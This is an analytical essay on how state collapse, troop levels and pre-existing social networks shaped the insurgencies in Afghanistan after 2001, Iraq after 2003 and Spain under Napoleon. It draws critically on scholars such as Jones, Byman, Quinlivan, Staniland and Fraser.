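In *The Rise of Afghanistan's Insurgency*, Jones (2008) argues that the collapse of governance after the Taliban fell was the critical precondition for their return in 2002. Officials in Kabul could neither deliver basic services nor keep order with the soldiers and police they had, and foreign governments sent too few troops to make up the difference. Jones thinks neither of the two usual explanations of civil war, grievance and greed, can account for the Afghan insurgency. Theories of grievance hold that people rebel because they are poor, oppressed or at odds with another ethnic group, while theories of greed hold that they rebel for profit, for example from drugs or minerals. The insurgents' leaders had a separate, ideological motive, which was to replace the government with one based on an extremist interpretation of Sunni Islam.

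In Jones's account, only the leaders need strong convictions. This helps explain how an insurgency could grow in a country where so many people had welcomed the fall of the old regime.

The central government in Kabul had never kept much order in the countryside. According to Roll Call's *Getting It Wrong Again* (2009), an article on Jones's work, rural stability had depended largely on local institutions. After the Soviet withdrawal in the late 1980s, warlords pushed the tribal councils aside, and the Taliban first rose to power by offering some basic services and a respite from the factional fighting. The Taliban's fall ended the harsh order they had imposed. The Americans then concentrated on hunting militants and left rural security to Karzai's new government. Levels of troops, police and aid were very low.

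Villagers were more likely to meet the police than any other part of the new state. In his RAND study, based partly on interviews with officers and repeated visits to their training centres, Jones found the police corrupt, incompetent, short of resources and often loyal to local commanders instead of the government. The Americans gave them little attention until 2005 and 2006, when the insurgency was already well under way, and Jones expected reform to take at least another decade. The districts most exposed to the Taliban also got the least aid, because development workers stayed away from much of the south and east to avoid the danger. Even the Provincial Reconstruction Teams, which foreign governments had set up to deliver aid in insecure places, worked only in pockets there.

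### The return of the warlords

Many of the commanders who controlled the police had been driven from power by the Taliban in the 1990s. They had supplied much of the ground force in 2001, with American money and weapons. Karzai had no army of his own and made several of them governors. Gul Agha Sherzai took back Kandahar, which he had governed before the Taliban, and Ismail Khan took back Herat. Sher Mohammad Akhundzada received Helmand, and Jan Mohammad Khan received Uruzgan.

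Under governors like these, a family from a tribe they didn't favor could be worse off than with no government at all. The governors put their militiamen into police uniforms, and these men charged tolls at checkpoints and seized land. The governors gave jobs and contracts to their own tribes, and they could get rid of rivals by denouncing them to American troops as Taliban.

Removing such a governor was also dangerous. In 2005 anti-drug officers found about nine tonnes of opium in Akhundzada's offices, and Britain, which was preparing to send troops to Helmand, insisted that he go. He later said that he had sent 3,000 of his men over to the Taliban because he could no longer pay them. He had reason to exaggerate how much the province needed him. But if the claim is even partly true, his dismissal led armed men who had lost their pay to join the insurgency, as the dissolution of the army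 had done in Iraq on a larger scale.

The warlord governors also blur Jones's distinction between state failure and grievance, because people whom the police rob have a grievance that comes directly from how they are governed. The distinction matters because adding police, the obvious remedy for a weak state, meant more extortion under a governor like Akhundzada.

State weakness by itself also cannot explain when and where the insurgency grew. The Afghan state had been weak for decades, and after 2001 it was weak nearly everywhere, yet the insurgency grew mainly in the south and east. *Unbeatable* similarly argues that a weak state and Pakistani support do not fully explain the Taliban's survival, which also depended on their social ties and their ability to adapt militarily. Jones can accept much of this, since he calls the collapse of governance a precondition and not the whole cause.

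### The looting of Iraq

Iraq had much more government to lose. Looting began almost as soon as Baghdad fell in April 2003, and it spread from Mosul in the north to Basra in the south. Hendrickson and Tucker (2005), in *Revisions in Need of Revising*, a study for the US Army War College, write that the looting left virtually no industrial plant, government ministry or cultural institution intact. This slightly overstates the damage, since American troops guarded the oil ministry. Elsewhere looters took computers, building materials and anything else they could sell. Local government had always depended on instructions from the capital, and in many places it ceased to exist. Rubbish piled up and the police almost vanished. In Najaf the Marines appointed a governor and later arrested him after finding out he was a criminal.

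American soldiers mostly watched the looting. Byman quotes an officer who recalled watching from a street corner as men carried a sofa past, and who said "it never occurred to me that I was going to be the guy" to get it back. The 3rd Infantry Division had no orders for the period after it took Baghdad. When troops arrested looters, they had nowhere to hold them and let them go.

The State Department's Future of Iraq Project and a projection by the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) had both warned of the disorder. But the CIA had also judged the Iraqi police to be largely well trained and professional. Byman calls them incompetent and brutal, and they were unable to restore order.

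The looting set back every later attempt to govern. The new authorities had to rebuild offices before they could run services from them, and the purge of senior Ba'athists in May removed many of the technocrats who knew how. Reiter (2011), in *The Poisoned Chalice of Foreign Imposed Regime Change*, argues that these dismissals undermined the supply of electricity and clean water, which fuelled the insurgency. Perhaps 250,000 tons of weapons were never accounted for. The Americans also lost much of their power to intimidate, because many Iraqis had expected the country that beat Saddam in three weeks to restore order just as quickly and took it less seriously when it did not.

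Armed groups filled the gap left by the government. In Iraq's poor Shia districts, the organisation of Muqtada al-Sadr, a young cleric from a revered family, policed the streets, delivered fuel and food, and helped the needy. Baghdad alone had several hundred revenge killings in May 2003, many of them by Shia against Sunnis.

Government collapsed in both the Sunni and Shia areas of Iraq, but the violence that followed differed. In the Shia south it consisted mostly of crime and fighting between rival factions, and few people attacked the coalition at first. In the Sunni west, armed groups soon began attacking American troops. The collapse let armed groups form in both regions, but whom they fought depended on local politics. Attacks were rare in the Kurdish provinces, which kept the administration and security forces they had run since the early 1990s. This supports the argument that the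 collapse of government made insurgency possible, though not conclusively, because the Kurds had also wanted the invasion.

### Broken states and civil war since 1920

Goran Peic and Dan Reiter tested a general version of the argument in *Foreign-Imposed Regime Change, State Power and Civil War Onset, 1920–2004*. They reasoned that an invasion damages the capital, the roads and the security forces, and that replacing a country's institutions removes the people who know how to run it. They therefore expected civil war to be more likely after a regime change that does both than after one that only replaces the leader.

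Peic and Reiter used data on whether, in each country and year, a civil war began and whether the country had undergone a foreign-imposed regime change in the previous five years. They separated regime changes that followed a war between states from the rest, and those that altered institutions from those that replaced only the leader. In their data, civil war begins in Afghanistan in 2003 and in Iraq in 2004. Because civil wars begin in only a tiny share of country-years, standard logistic regression tends to underestimate their probability. Peic and Reiter used a "rare events" version that corrects for this, and they controlled for factors such as income, democracy and ethnic diversity. They found, as described above, that a regime change almost never causes a civil war unless it both follows an interstate war and alters institutions, and even then it does not always cause one.

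Reiter later wrote that regime change after an interstate war makes the onset of civil war eight times more likely. The resulting risk depends on the starting risk. If a country normally had a 1 per cent chance of civil war each year, an eightfold increase would raise it to 8 per cent, and the chance of a war beginning within five years would rise from about 5 per cent to about 34 per cent. On these assumptions, about two countries in three would still avoid civil war over that period.

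The statistics show a pattern but do not establish that damage to the state causes it. The analysis uses war and institutional change as proxies for lost state power, but both have other effects that could also explain the pattern. A lost war scatters soldiers and weapons, and new institutions give those who lose out a reason to fight. The result also depends on how researchers classify institutional change. Peic and Reiter found no statistically significant link with civil war when they used an alternative measure of imposed institutions.

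Reiter asserts in his essay that few factors are more likely than foreign troops to inspire support for an insurgency. That may well be true of Iraq, but his own statistics neither confirm nor rule out that occupation troops make civil war more likely after a regime change. Foreign soldiers can both provoke and suppress resistance, and the two effects could partly cancel out in a large set of cases.

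### Counting the troops

An invader who has brought down a government can try to keep order with soldiers. To estimate how many are needed, Quinlivan (1995), in *Force Requirements in Stability Operations*, used the force ratio, the number of security personnel per 1,000 inhabitants, counting soldiers and police, foreign and local. He argued that the number needed depends on the size of the population and has little to do with the number of guerrillas, because most of the force has to protect and control ordinary people.

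The United States has about 2.3 police officers per 1,000 people in peacetime, and the American constabulary in occupied Germany had 2.2. India used 5.7 per 1,000 against Sikh militants in Punjab, and the American intervention in the Dominican Republic in 1965 reached 6.6. Britain had about 20 per 1,000 against a communist insurgency in Malaya in the early 1950s, and about the same in Northern Ireland.

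Quinlivan set no minimum, but other writers turned those last two cases into a rule that an occupier needs 20 per 1,000 people. He wrote that his examples illustrated his argument but did not prove it, and that adequate numbers were necessary but not sufficient. The Dupuy Institute's *Force Ratios and Counterinsurgency II* (2016) points out that he had only 13 cases. The rule is still useful for comparing the three wars.

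| Case | Population | Needed at 20 per 1,000 | Foreign troops | Actual ratio per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq, fall of Baghdad, April 2003 | 25 million | 500,000 | under 100,000 | under 4 |
| Iraq, May 2003 | 25 million | 500,000 | about 185,000 | about 7 |
| Afghanistan, 2002 | 25 million | 500,000 | about 15,000 | 0.6 |
| Afghanistan, 2010 | 28 million | 560,000 | about 140,000 | 5 |
| Spain, around 1811 | 10.5 million | 210,000 | about 300,000 | about 29 |

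The populations are rounded, and Afghanistan has never completed a census. The Afghan troop figure for 2002 is from mid-2003, when Washington Monthly's *Faux Pax Americana* (2003) put American and allied soldiers there at 15,000. The 2002 force was probably no larger, and for any plausible population the ratio of troops to inhabitants was below one per 1,000. StrategyPage's *Peacekeeping* (2003) gives similar ratios for October 2003, with 6 per 1,000 in Iraq and 0.5 in Afghanistan.

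Quinlivan also counted local forces, so the table understates the later Afghan effort. By late 2010 Afghanistan had about 250,000 soldiers and police on paper, and adding them brings the ratio to about 14 per 1,000 inhabitants. In Iraq, foreign and Iraqi forces together reached 20 per 1,000 at the peak of the American reinforcement in 2007. The ratio was lowest during the looting, when forces were most needed, because the Iraqi police had largely disappeared and fewer than 100,000 coalition troops were inside the country.

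### Why numbers did not save the French

The French in Spain exceeded the rule by a wide margin. The 300,000 is the estimate for early 1810, and French strength was at least as high in 1811. Subtracting a quarter for the sick and for troops fighting in Portugal still leaves a ratio of about 21. The ratio would be higher if the population included only the provinces the French held.

Quinlivan limited his reasoning to operations in which the opposition has not progressed to mobile warfare with large units, so it does not really cover a war like the one in Spain. The French faced Wellington's army and several Spanish ones, and they were also besieging Cádiz. The troops in the siege lines were not protecting villages. Many others guarded roads and escorted couriers and convoys, which kept the army supplied but did little to control the population.

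They also had few local police. In Malaya nearly two-thirds of the full-time security force of 111,000 were police or special constables. Joseph Bonaparte's government never had a comparable force and could not pay for one. In February 1810 Napoleon placed several northern provinces under French generals, who kept the revenue for their armies. Troops fed themselves by requisition, so people lost more in districts with more troops. French soldiers could collect food and money at gunpoint, but this did not replace the courts and officials that Spaniards had obeyed before 1808.

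*Tailored Force Requirements for Counterinsurgency Strategies* reports that campaigns abroad need a higher troop density than campaigns at home, and that a foreign army relying on coercion needs a higher density than one trying to win over the population. The French in Spain were a foreign army and relied heavily on coercion.

### Tests of the rule

Later studies using larger sets of cases disagree about whether troop density predicts the outcome of insurgencies. The Dupuy Institute's *Force Ratios and Counterinsurgency III* (2016) compares seven statistical studies. Goode, Friedman, and Kneece and colleagues found a meaningful relationship, while Hossack, Lawrence, and Blaho and Kaiser found none. Where analysts do find an effect, the chance of success seems to rise gradually with troop density rather than jump at a threshold. A regression on past campaigns gives an even chance of success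 at 16 troops per 1,000 people and a three-in-four chance at 40, with no jump at 20.

The US Army's 2006 counterinsurgency manual endorsed Quinlivan's approach, which called for about 20 security personnel per 1,000 residents, according to Small Wars Journal. The 2009 manual for all the services left out that figure, and by 2014 neither manual contained any benchmark for force size.

In the Dupuy Institute's analysis of 83 cases, led by Christopher Lawrence, outcomes closely tracked the number of troops per insurgent, a measure Quinlivan had dismissed. In those cases, the government's side nearly always won when it had more than ten troops per insurgent. In Spain the French had between six and nine soldiers for each estimated partisan. In Iraq the coalition had about 30 for each estimated insurgent in November 2003, but only seven to nine by July 2004, because the estimated number of insurgents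 had quadrupled.

The Iraqi figures also show why this ratio is a poor guide for planners. Nobody knows before an invasion how many insurgents there will be, and a comfortable ratio in the first months can disappear as the insurgency grows, even if no troops leave. The ratio also partly reflects the outcome it is supposed to predict, because a government that is winning, for whatever reason, will face fewer insurgents as the war goes on.

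### Was Iraq's insurgency avoidable?

Byman asks whether the insurgency in Iraq in 2003 was an avoidable failure of policy or whether conditions in the country made it inevitable. Much of the case that it was avoidable rests on the weakness of the early resistance, whose attacks were small and badly organised. Several Sunni clerics condemned violence against American soldiers, and many of them turned to resistance only over the summer, as disorder continued. Byman thinks the unrest might have amounted to little more than banditry if the Americans had sent many troops to the troubled areas, won over the tribes as they began to do in 2006, and reassured Sunnis about their future.

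American officials also had better options. A plan from the 1990s called for an invasion force of 400,000, and the Army's chief of staff, Eric Shinseki, told the Senate before the war that the occupation would need several hundred thousand soldiers. Donald Rumsfeld, the defence secretary, kept the force much smaller, and General Tommy Franks halted reinforcements when Baghdad fell. Byman judges that Bush had enough support at home to ask for far more troops and money and still go to war. Officials also made no political settlement in advance, partly because open planning for a long occupation would have given the war's opponents an argument against it.

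However, Byman lists problems that no plan could have removed. Sunni Arabs, about a fifth of the population, were bound to lose power in any fair election. Most remedies had drawbacks. Keeping more Ba'athists in office would have angered the Shia and the Kurds, and more foreign soldiers would have strengthened the sense of occupation. Once the regime had fallen, local ports and airfields could not have handled another 100,000 troops at short notice. Byman argues that even 200,000 more would have helped only marginally without training in counterinsurgency.

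Byman concludes that better decisions would have made a full-blown insurgency in Iraq less likely and reduced its scale. But he thinks no single change would have transformed the outcome, and some strife was probably unavoidable. Hendrickson and Tucker consider anarchy and insurgency virtually inevitable once the invasion had broken the state. They argue that even a plan designed to deal with disorder would have left a gap between the fall of the government and the arrival of enough troops to replace it.

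They also doubt that there were enough troops. The troop ratio of the peacekeeping mission in Bosnia would have required 364,000 soldiers in Iraq, and that of the Kosovo mission 480,000, yet keeping between 108,000 and 150,000 there already strained the American army badly. They think a much larger force would have been possible only if most of it had gone home by autumn 2003. The size of the American forces supports this view. The active US Army and Marine Corps together had fewer than 700,000 people, so 500,000 would have been more than 70 per cent of that total. By Quinlivan's calculation, deploying just a third of a force on six-month tours leaves soldiers only a year between deployments.

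This is a strong argument against keeping 20 troops per 1,000 inhabitants in Iraq for years with American forces alone, but a weaker one about April 2003. Hendrickson and Tucker concede that a different plan could probably have saved important ministries from the looters, and they treat this as a minor gain. But if the loss of working government gave armed groups their opening, the ministries mattered a great deal. Guarding them required orders and a few thousand soldiers, and the protection of the oil ministry shows that it was feasible. Intact ministries would have given the new authorities offices, records and staff from the first week, and it is reasonable to think that fewer Iraqis would then have had to depend on a militia. They would not have stopped the looting of Mosul or reconciled Sunnis to their loss of power.

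## How local ties rebuilt armed groups

A Taliban fighter back in his village in 2002, or an Iraqi officer without a salary in 2003, had some military skill, perhaps a grievance, and little to fear from the police. To become an insurgent, he still had to find other people willing to fight and be fairly sure that none of them would inform on him to the Americans. A regular army avoids this problem with barracks, pay and a chain of command. Without these, people turn to those they already trust, such as relatives, neighbours, former classmates and men they have fought beside.

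In *Networks of Rebellion*, the political scientist Paul Staniland (2014) uses these connections to explain why some insurgent groups hold together and others split. He distinguishes horizontal ties, which link organisers to one another, often across long distances, from vertical ties, which link organisers to local communities. For example, two organisers who attended the same religious school and now live in different provinces have a horizontal tie, while a commander has a vertical tie to the valley where his cousins farm. Staniland argues that the founders of an armed group usually take over networks that people formed earlier for other purposes, such as worship, politics or a previous war.

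In *Inside Rebellion* (2006), Jeremy Weinstein uses the term "social endowments" for the shared beliefs, expectations and norms that a leader can draw on within an ethnic, religious, cultural or ideological group. He contrasts them with economic endowments, meaning money from minerals, taxes, crime or a foreign patron. A leader with money can pay recruits at once, but he will attract many people who want a quick gain. Without money, he can only promise rewards after victory, and people believe such promises mainly when they come from someone who shares their faith, kinship or cause. Those who join on these terms tend to be more committed. A defeated movement usually loses its treasury along with its capital city, which pushes it towards recruiting through social endowments.

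### Why a group can re-form without its headquarters

An invader who destroys a headquarters stops it from issuing orders, distributing money and settling quarrels between commanders, but the commanders still know one another and their men. A commander can visit the fighters who served under him, and he remembers who was steady and who talked too much. Each fighter can vouch for a brother or a cousin, and their families provide food, shelter and warning of patrols. The commander also contacts old comrades in neighbouring districts, and they agree on whom to obey. The group needs an office or much money only when it wants to fight on a larger scale.

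Perkoski and Worsnop (2025) argue in *Veterans, Novices, and Patterns of Rebel Recruitment* that insurgents most need experienced fighters when they are building or rebuilding an organisation, changing how they fight or competing with rivals. At other times, the drawbacks of veterans can outweigh their benefits. This may help explain why the Iraqi insurgency could grow even though only a small share of the former soldiers joined it.

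Staniland sorts armed groups into four types by the strength of their ties.

| Type | Ties among organisers | Ties to communities | Typical trouble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated | Strong | Strong | Overwhelming force, or growing too fast |
| Vanguard | Strong | Weak | Loss of leaders, disobedient local units |
| Parochial | Weak | Strong | Feuds between local leaders |
| Fragmented | Weak | Weak | Splits at every level |

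Two groups that fought Indian rule in Kashmir show how local ties helped armed groups withstand the loss of leaders. The Jammu and Kashmir Liberation Front grew out of a close circle of middle-class intellectuals with few links to the countryside, and losing its leaders hurt it badly. Hizbul Mujahideen grew out of an Islamist movement with local roots and withstood such losses better. India defeated it by cutting its links to local communities.

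Weinstein expects groups with a rich patron to attract opportunists and abuse civilians. But Staniland's *Organizing Insurgency* found that several Kashmiri groups that received substantial Pakistani funding and training between 1988 and 2003 differed widely in discipline, and that their existing networks determined how they used the money. On this view, foreign money strengthens groups with good networks but may ruin those without them.

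*Roundtable, Volume VII, No. 16* (McAllister, Christia and colleagues, 2015) contains three reviews of Staniland's book and his reply. Fotini Christia suspects that analysts can assign a group to a type only in hindsight. Idean Salehyan finds the theory better at explaining how groups organise than how wars end. Kathleen Cunningham notes that Staniland says little about governments that make concessions to their opponents. Staniland replies to Christia that he classified several groups, including the Afghan Taliban, while they were still fighting. He accepts Cunningham's point and calls his treatment of the state the book's biggest weakness.

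Christia's objection matters for all three wars. Nearly every network in a defeated country has members who know and trust one another, and most never produce an armed group, so finding an old school or tribe behind a group that survived doesn't show that those ties explain its survival. The argument that local ties rebuilt armed groups is more convincing where the ties clearly existed before the invasion and witnesses can describe people using them.

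### The Taliban's schools and fronts

The Taliban meet the first of these conditions. Theo Farrell's *Unbeatable* traces the movement to a network of religious schools in Pakistan that taught the Deobandi form of Sunni Islam. Thousands of their students fought the Soviet army in the 1980s. They belonged to "fronts", each under a prominent leader who passed foreign weapons and money down to his field commanders. Greater Kandahar alone had dozens of Taliban fronts and hundreds of commanders. Fighters were loyal to their commander and the head of their front, and this loyalty did not depend on control of Kabul.

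The network had already survived one period of inactivity. *Taliban Networks in Afghanistan* (Giustozzi, 2012) reports that most of these fronts belonged to a clerical party that demobilised in 1992 and took almost no part in the civil war that followed. In 1994 the Taliban re-emerged as a movement of their own. So by the time the Americans drove them from power in 2001, many of their leaders had fought as guerrillas, gone home and taken up arms again within a decade.

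Many Taliban went home in 2002. One commander told Farrell's researchers that when Karzai became president the Taliban "were not fighting, they were in their houses". The US government ruled out talks, and Karzai did not respond to several Taliban approaches. American special forces hunted former fighters and also seized people with no connection to the movement. Several interviewees said they fought again because of these raids and the return of the warlords.

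The first fronts revived without instructions from any central leadership. In mid-2002 Jalaluddin Haqqani, who had been the Taliban's minister of tribal affairs, began calling up his old front in the east, and his men were operating in Paktia and Khost later that year. Senior Taliban formed their leadership council, in the Pakistani city of Quetta, only in March 2003. Mullah Omar was in hiding, so his deputy, Abdul Ghani Baradar, chaired it. The council brought together fronts that had already begun to re-form, and the commanders in the south accepted its authority because they knew its members.

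The council then set up a government in exile. It appointed governors for Kandahar and Helmand in 2003 and 2004, and for other southern and eastern provinces in 2005. Outsiders called them shadow governors, since Karzai's governors held the official posts. Twelve commissions in Pakistan handled military affairs, finance, health and other matters. Most of this had little effect on village life at first, but the new structure gave scattered commanders a common hierarchy and someone to appeal to in a dispute.

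### From the first visit to control of a district

The Taliban's return to the rural south followed a regular pattern from 2004. A few men would visit a village, contact sympathisers and find out who supported the government. They threatened or killed pro-government elders and clerics. Once they felt safer, they held open meetings, and mullahs came to preach holy war. Larger groups of fighters arrived only after this preparation. Giustozzi sees a similar sequence in the 1980s, when political agents tested the ground and small teams made an area safe before local recruiting began.

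Elders in Musa Qala, a district in northern Helmand, recalled that Taliban members entered secretly in 2004 and told some villages that they were coming back to fight the government. The Taliban returned in force in 2005 and within two or three months held every village, leaving the government only the district centre. A count of attacks would largely have missed the secret contacts of 2004 that made this advance possible.

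Threats and murder were part of this method, so not every village that let the Taliban in did so willingly. The Taliban knew from existing ties whom they could approach and whom they had to silence. Local quarrels also gave some communities their own reason to help.

The Ishaqzai, a Pashtun tribe in Helmand's Sangin district, had been rivals of the Alizai and Alikozai for generations. Under the Taliban government, Ishaqzai men held several important provincial posts, including the governorship. After the Taliban fell, Karzai gave the governorship to Akhundzada, an Alizai, and an Alikozai warlord became head of the provincial secret police. According to Mike Martin, a historian of Helmand whom Farrell cites, both men used their positions to tax, harass and rob the Ishaqzai. An Alikozai conceded in 2007 that the Ishaqzai "had no choice but to fight back".

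The Taliban had old connections among the Ishaqzai, and these became far more useful when the tribe was excluded from office. The Taliban were now the only force likely to protect an Ishaqzai farmer from his tribe's rivals, so the new government had in effect helped its enemies recruit. Staniland's theory explains this part of the story least well, as he admits, because the outcome depended on what the state offered and to whom. If the government had appointed a governor from a neutral tribe, or given the Ishaqzai a share of posts, the Taliban might have kept only a few old friends in Sangin rather than gaining the support of a community in revolt.

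The Taliban kept some of this support by settling disputes. They could not run schools or clinics, but their judges heard cases about land, trade and family matters. Villagers used these courts because the judges ruled quickly and took no bribes, whereas a man could lose more land by going to an official court than he stood to win.

### What loose organisation cost the Taliban

The Taliban consisted of personal followings, which made them hard to destroy but also hard to command. An interpreter who listened to Taliban radio for the British in Kajaki, another Helmand district, described commanders trying to pass the fighting on to one another. Baradar and Mullah Dadullah, a prominent front leader, were bitter rivals. In August 2007 Haqqani's network declared its autonomy from Quetta, and a council based in Peshawar did the same in 2009. Neither openly challenged Quetta's primacy, and most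 fighters kept some loyalty to Mullah Omar whichever front they belonged to. The Taliban's horizontal ties were thus strong enough to prevent a breakup but not to produce an obedient army.

Giustozzi describes this as a trade-off between resilience and efficiency. His example is Zhari, a district near Kandahar where the Taliban controlled almost all the countryside by early 2010, with a few hundred full-time fighters and several courts. A large foreign and Afghan operation that year inflicted heavy losses on them and ended their permanent bases. They began filtering back in the spring of 2011. By July their numbers had partly recovered, and local people thought they had as much control as before. To survive, they now rotated fighters and judges through the district, often using outsiders. Villagers found it harder to know whom they were dealing with, so the Taliban had protected their organisation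 partly by weakening their local ties.

### How far to trust the interviews

Much of this account rests on interviews. Afghan researchers working for Farrell's project interviewed 282 Taliban and 138 other local people in 2011–12 and 2014–15. They did not pay the interviewees, and they concealed the exact places and dates to protect them. Farrell warns that the Taliban exaggerated their public support and avoided discussing Pakistani intelligence, whose help the next section describes. He based each main finding on several interviews and compared it with published research where he could.

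These precautions guard against individual lies better than shared ones. The interviews took place six to thirteen years after the events of 2002–2005, and by then the Taliban had agreed on a flattering story in which American raids forced peaceful men back to war. The story may still be largely true, since non-Taliban elders also complained of the raids and the warlords. But accounts from men who returned to the fight cannot show how many others stayed home for good, so the interviews are much better evidence of how the Taliban recovered than of what share of the old movement took part.

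### Who the Spanish guerrillas were

Historians still disagree about who fought in Spain and why, although its archives are far richer than those for Afghanistan or Iraq. The older view was that the whole people took up arms for king, church and country. John Tone (2005), in *The Fatal Knot*, offers a narrower explanation for Navarre, in the north, where the guerrillas were strongest. He finds that they were peasants who owned land and had the means to resist, rather than bandits or selfless patriots. They fought to protect the old order in Navarre and their own place in it.

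Charles Esdaile, a British historian of the war, takes a much less flattering view. Brimer's *Motivations for Resistance*, a cadet's paper from the US military academy at West Point, draws heavily on his work and describes bands full of deserters, men hoping for plunder and soldiers tired of losing pitched battles to the French. Many Spaniards hated military service and bribed officials or claimed disability to escape it. One official the government sent to recover deserters reported that he could recruit nobody and feared for his life. For men like these, a band offered food, loot and promotion without the discipline of a regiment.

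The social historian Ronald Fraser tried to settle part of the argument with a database of 751 guerrillas. He defends his results in a reply to Mark Lawrence's critical review, published with it in Reviews in History as *Napoleon’s Cursed War*. Members of the elite, including clergy, made up 28.5 per cent of leaders, and the labouring classes 20.7 per cent. Among all guerrillas, the elite made up only 20.9 per cent and the labouring classes 26.3 per cent. Small farmers alone made up 11.3 per cent, more than the clergy's 8.2 per cent. The figures do not add up to 100, which Fraser attributes to the way he weighted them.

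Just under half of Spain's agricultural workers had no land, according to New Left Review, yet Fraser found hardly any landless labourers among the guerrillas. If poverty and the hope of loot had been the main attraction, many of these men should have joined. Fraser argues that they stayed out because they had no crops to defend against French foragers. Small farmers were most common in the north, and by 1811 most of the sixteen largest guerrilla forces operated there.

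This supports Tone, but less firmly than it first appears. Landless labourers were concentrated in the south, most of which the French occupied only in 1810, so geography may account for some of their absence. The sample is also small. *New Left Review* puts the guerrillas at about 55,000 men at their height in 1811–12, and 751 names are under 1.5 per cent of that. Ordinary followers also leave fewer records than leaders do. The categories "farmer" and "deserter" overlap too, because a farmer's son who ran away from his regiment was both.

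Fraser and his critic Lawrence disagree less than the tone of their exchange suggests. Fraser defends the guerrillas as a form of popular resistance, but he says they fought more to protect their families, homes and property than out of patriotism. He also accepts that they conscripted men by force and terrorised village authorities. Lawrence objects to Fraser's description of the guerrillas as the villagers' own kin. He notes that the forces of the Navarrese leader Francisco Espoz y Mina mistreated the people of Zaragoza after the city's liberation in 1813, and that both sides pillaged Catalan villages. A band could belong to one valley and behave like an invader in the next, which is typical of vertical ties.

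Bands that abused their own districts lost local support. Brimer, citing Tone, reports that guerrilla banditry in Navarre and Aragon led some people to accept the French. Using information from Spanish civilians, French troops caught up with Juan Martín, the leader known as El Empecinado, and killed 180 of his men.

Some Spanish bands drew on ties from a garrison, a workplace or a valley. *Guerrilla* (Carrasco Álvarez, 2025) lists a band of soldiers from the Madrid garrison who began harassing the French near the capital in May 1808, before most of Spain had risen. In November 1809 a corporal in the customs guard of Ciudad Real formed a band from his fellow employees. In the Roncal valley in the Pyrenees, local leaders beat a French column in May 1809. The French destroyed the valley's resistance in August, but by November one of those leaders, Gregorio Cruchaga, had taken a handful of the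 valley's men to join a larger band in Navarre.

### Juntas and licensed bands

Such ties produced many small groups but gave them no reason to cooperate. In Spain, insurgent committees called juntas partly linked these groups. About 29 juntas appeared in 1808, and *New Left Review* reports that town officials, clergy and army officers dominated them, with very few merchants or labourers. These leaders were local notables who already knew one another and whom people were used to obeying. In September 1808 the juntas came under a Central Junta, which tried to direct the war nationally.

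Antonio Moliner Prada (2008), in *La articulación militar de la resistencia*, shows how this government tried to bring the bands under its authority. The first bands had formed spontaneously before the Central Junta issued a regulation for them on 28 December 1808. It provided for *partidas* of respectable citizens and *cuadrillas* of former smugglers, who received an amnesty. The model band had 50 horsemen and 50 men on foot. Its members were to receive pay and keep what they captured, and its leaders held military rank. The band answered to the army's generals but had some freedom of action. The regulation was also meant to stop deserters from hiding in the bands.

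A second measure, of 17 April 1809, went further. Governments licensed private ships, known as privateers, to attack their enemies, and the measure applied the same idea to war on land. Anyone in the occupied provinces could take up arms, even prohibited ones, attack French soldiers and seize their supplies, and the Junta would treat this as service to the nation. At the end of the year the Junta added rules for "crusade" bands under priests and friars.

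Provincial juntas and generals also authorised leaders by name. The junta of Badajoz licensed Toribio Bustamante, known as Caracol ("the Snail"), in April 1809. El Empecinado spent January of that year attacking couriers and small convoys, and by late November the junta of Guadalajara had put him in charge of 300 horsemen and 200 infantry.

Fraser estimated that only a sixth of the recorded bands began in 1808, so about five in six formed after the first regulation. The rules did not necessarily produce them, because French occupation spread in the same years and many leaders started without permission. But a licence gave a local chief rank, a claim to supplies and a reason to deal with the authorities. It did not ensure obedience. Generals complained that the bands took their food and their best cavalrymen, and juntas quarrelled with guerrilla leaders over control of districts. In September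 1811 the government ordered the dissolution of bands that troubled the population, and in July 1812 it reduced the leaders' independence.

### Tribes, mosques and officers in Iraq

Iraqi insurgents had no juntas and no council like the one in Quetta. The most detailed evidence about their origins comes from Anbar, the largely Sunni province west of Baghdad. The American military wrote a long study of the insurgency there in 2007 and later declassified part of it. *Monotheism and Struggle* (Ashlar 2024), an article in a Marxist magazine, quotes the study at length. Ashlar sympathises with resistance to the occupation, so his quotations are more useful than his conclusions. The quoted passages describe three sets of ties, all of which Saddam Hussein had strengthened without meaning to prepare an insurgency.

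Tribes were one of these local ties in Iraq. Saddam's Ba'ath party had long tried to suppress tribal loyalty, but after the Shia and Kurdish revolts of 1991 he needed the Sunni tribes. He gave them legal standing, weapons and their own militias, and in December 1992 he declared the Ba'ath "the tribe of all the tribes". People from Anbar came to hold more mid-level party posts than people from any other region, and they used them to promote relatives. One former official recalled that whole families joined the party together as part of the tribe. During the years of sanctions, kin across the border also made smuggling profitable. When the party collapsed, Anbari officials lost their posts but kept their family ties, weapons and smuggling routes.

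Mosques gained importance in a similar way. In 1993 Saddam launched a "Faith Campaign" to win over an increasingly religious public. His government built hundreds of mosques, hired clerics and raised their pay. It kept persecuting Salafists, Sunni hard-liners who want to practice Islam as they believe early Muslims did, but some had an underground network by then. Once party officials disappeared in April 2003, clerics were among the few people in Anbar with both public authority and a place where men could gather without attracting attention.

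Former Iraqi officers and intelligence men had contacts from their service. Before the war, some senior intelligence officers planned to hide weapons, take over Sunni mosques in religious disguise and kill returning exiles who might identify them. These plans help explain why some groups began so quickly. Only a few people knew of the plans, so they do not contradict the finding that Saddam had no national plan for an insurgency.

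Fallujah, a city of roughly 300,000 people, had all three kinds of ties. Many residents had worked for the army, the police or the intelligence services, and nearly everyone had tribal relatives in the surrounding villages. Religious militants had been blowing up cinemas and music shops in the city since the 1990s. One of these militants, an electrician named Umar Hadid, later helped lead the city's defence against the Americans.

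These networks overlapped within a town but seldom reached across the country, and produced many separate groups. The Islamic Army in Iraq and the 1920 Revolution Brigades drew mainly on Iraqi Sunnis, with many former soldiers in the Islamic Army. Al-Qaeda in Iraq formed around the Jordanian Abu Musab al-Zarqawi and included veterans of training camps in Afghanistan. Izzat Ibrahim al-Douri, one of Saddam's closest deputies, led a group that combined Ba'athist politics with the Naqshbandi order of Sufi Islam. In Staniland's terms, many of the Sunni groups look parochial, with firm roots in particular places and weak links to one another. Muqtada al-Sadr's Shia movement had a wider reach. He inherited a network of preachers and followers from his father, whom gunmen had murdered in 1999.

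The early insurgency in Iraq was easy to start and hard to stop because it was fragmented. A dozen men from one tribe could plant bombs without waiting for orders or money. If the Americans broke up their cell, groups in the next town lost nothing. In April 2004 American troops faced Sunni fighters in Fallujah and an uprising by Sadr's militia at the same time, though the two had no common command.

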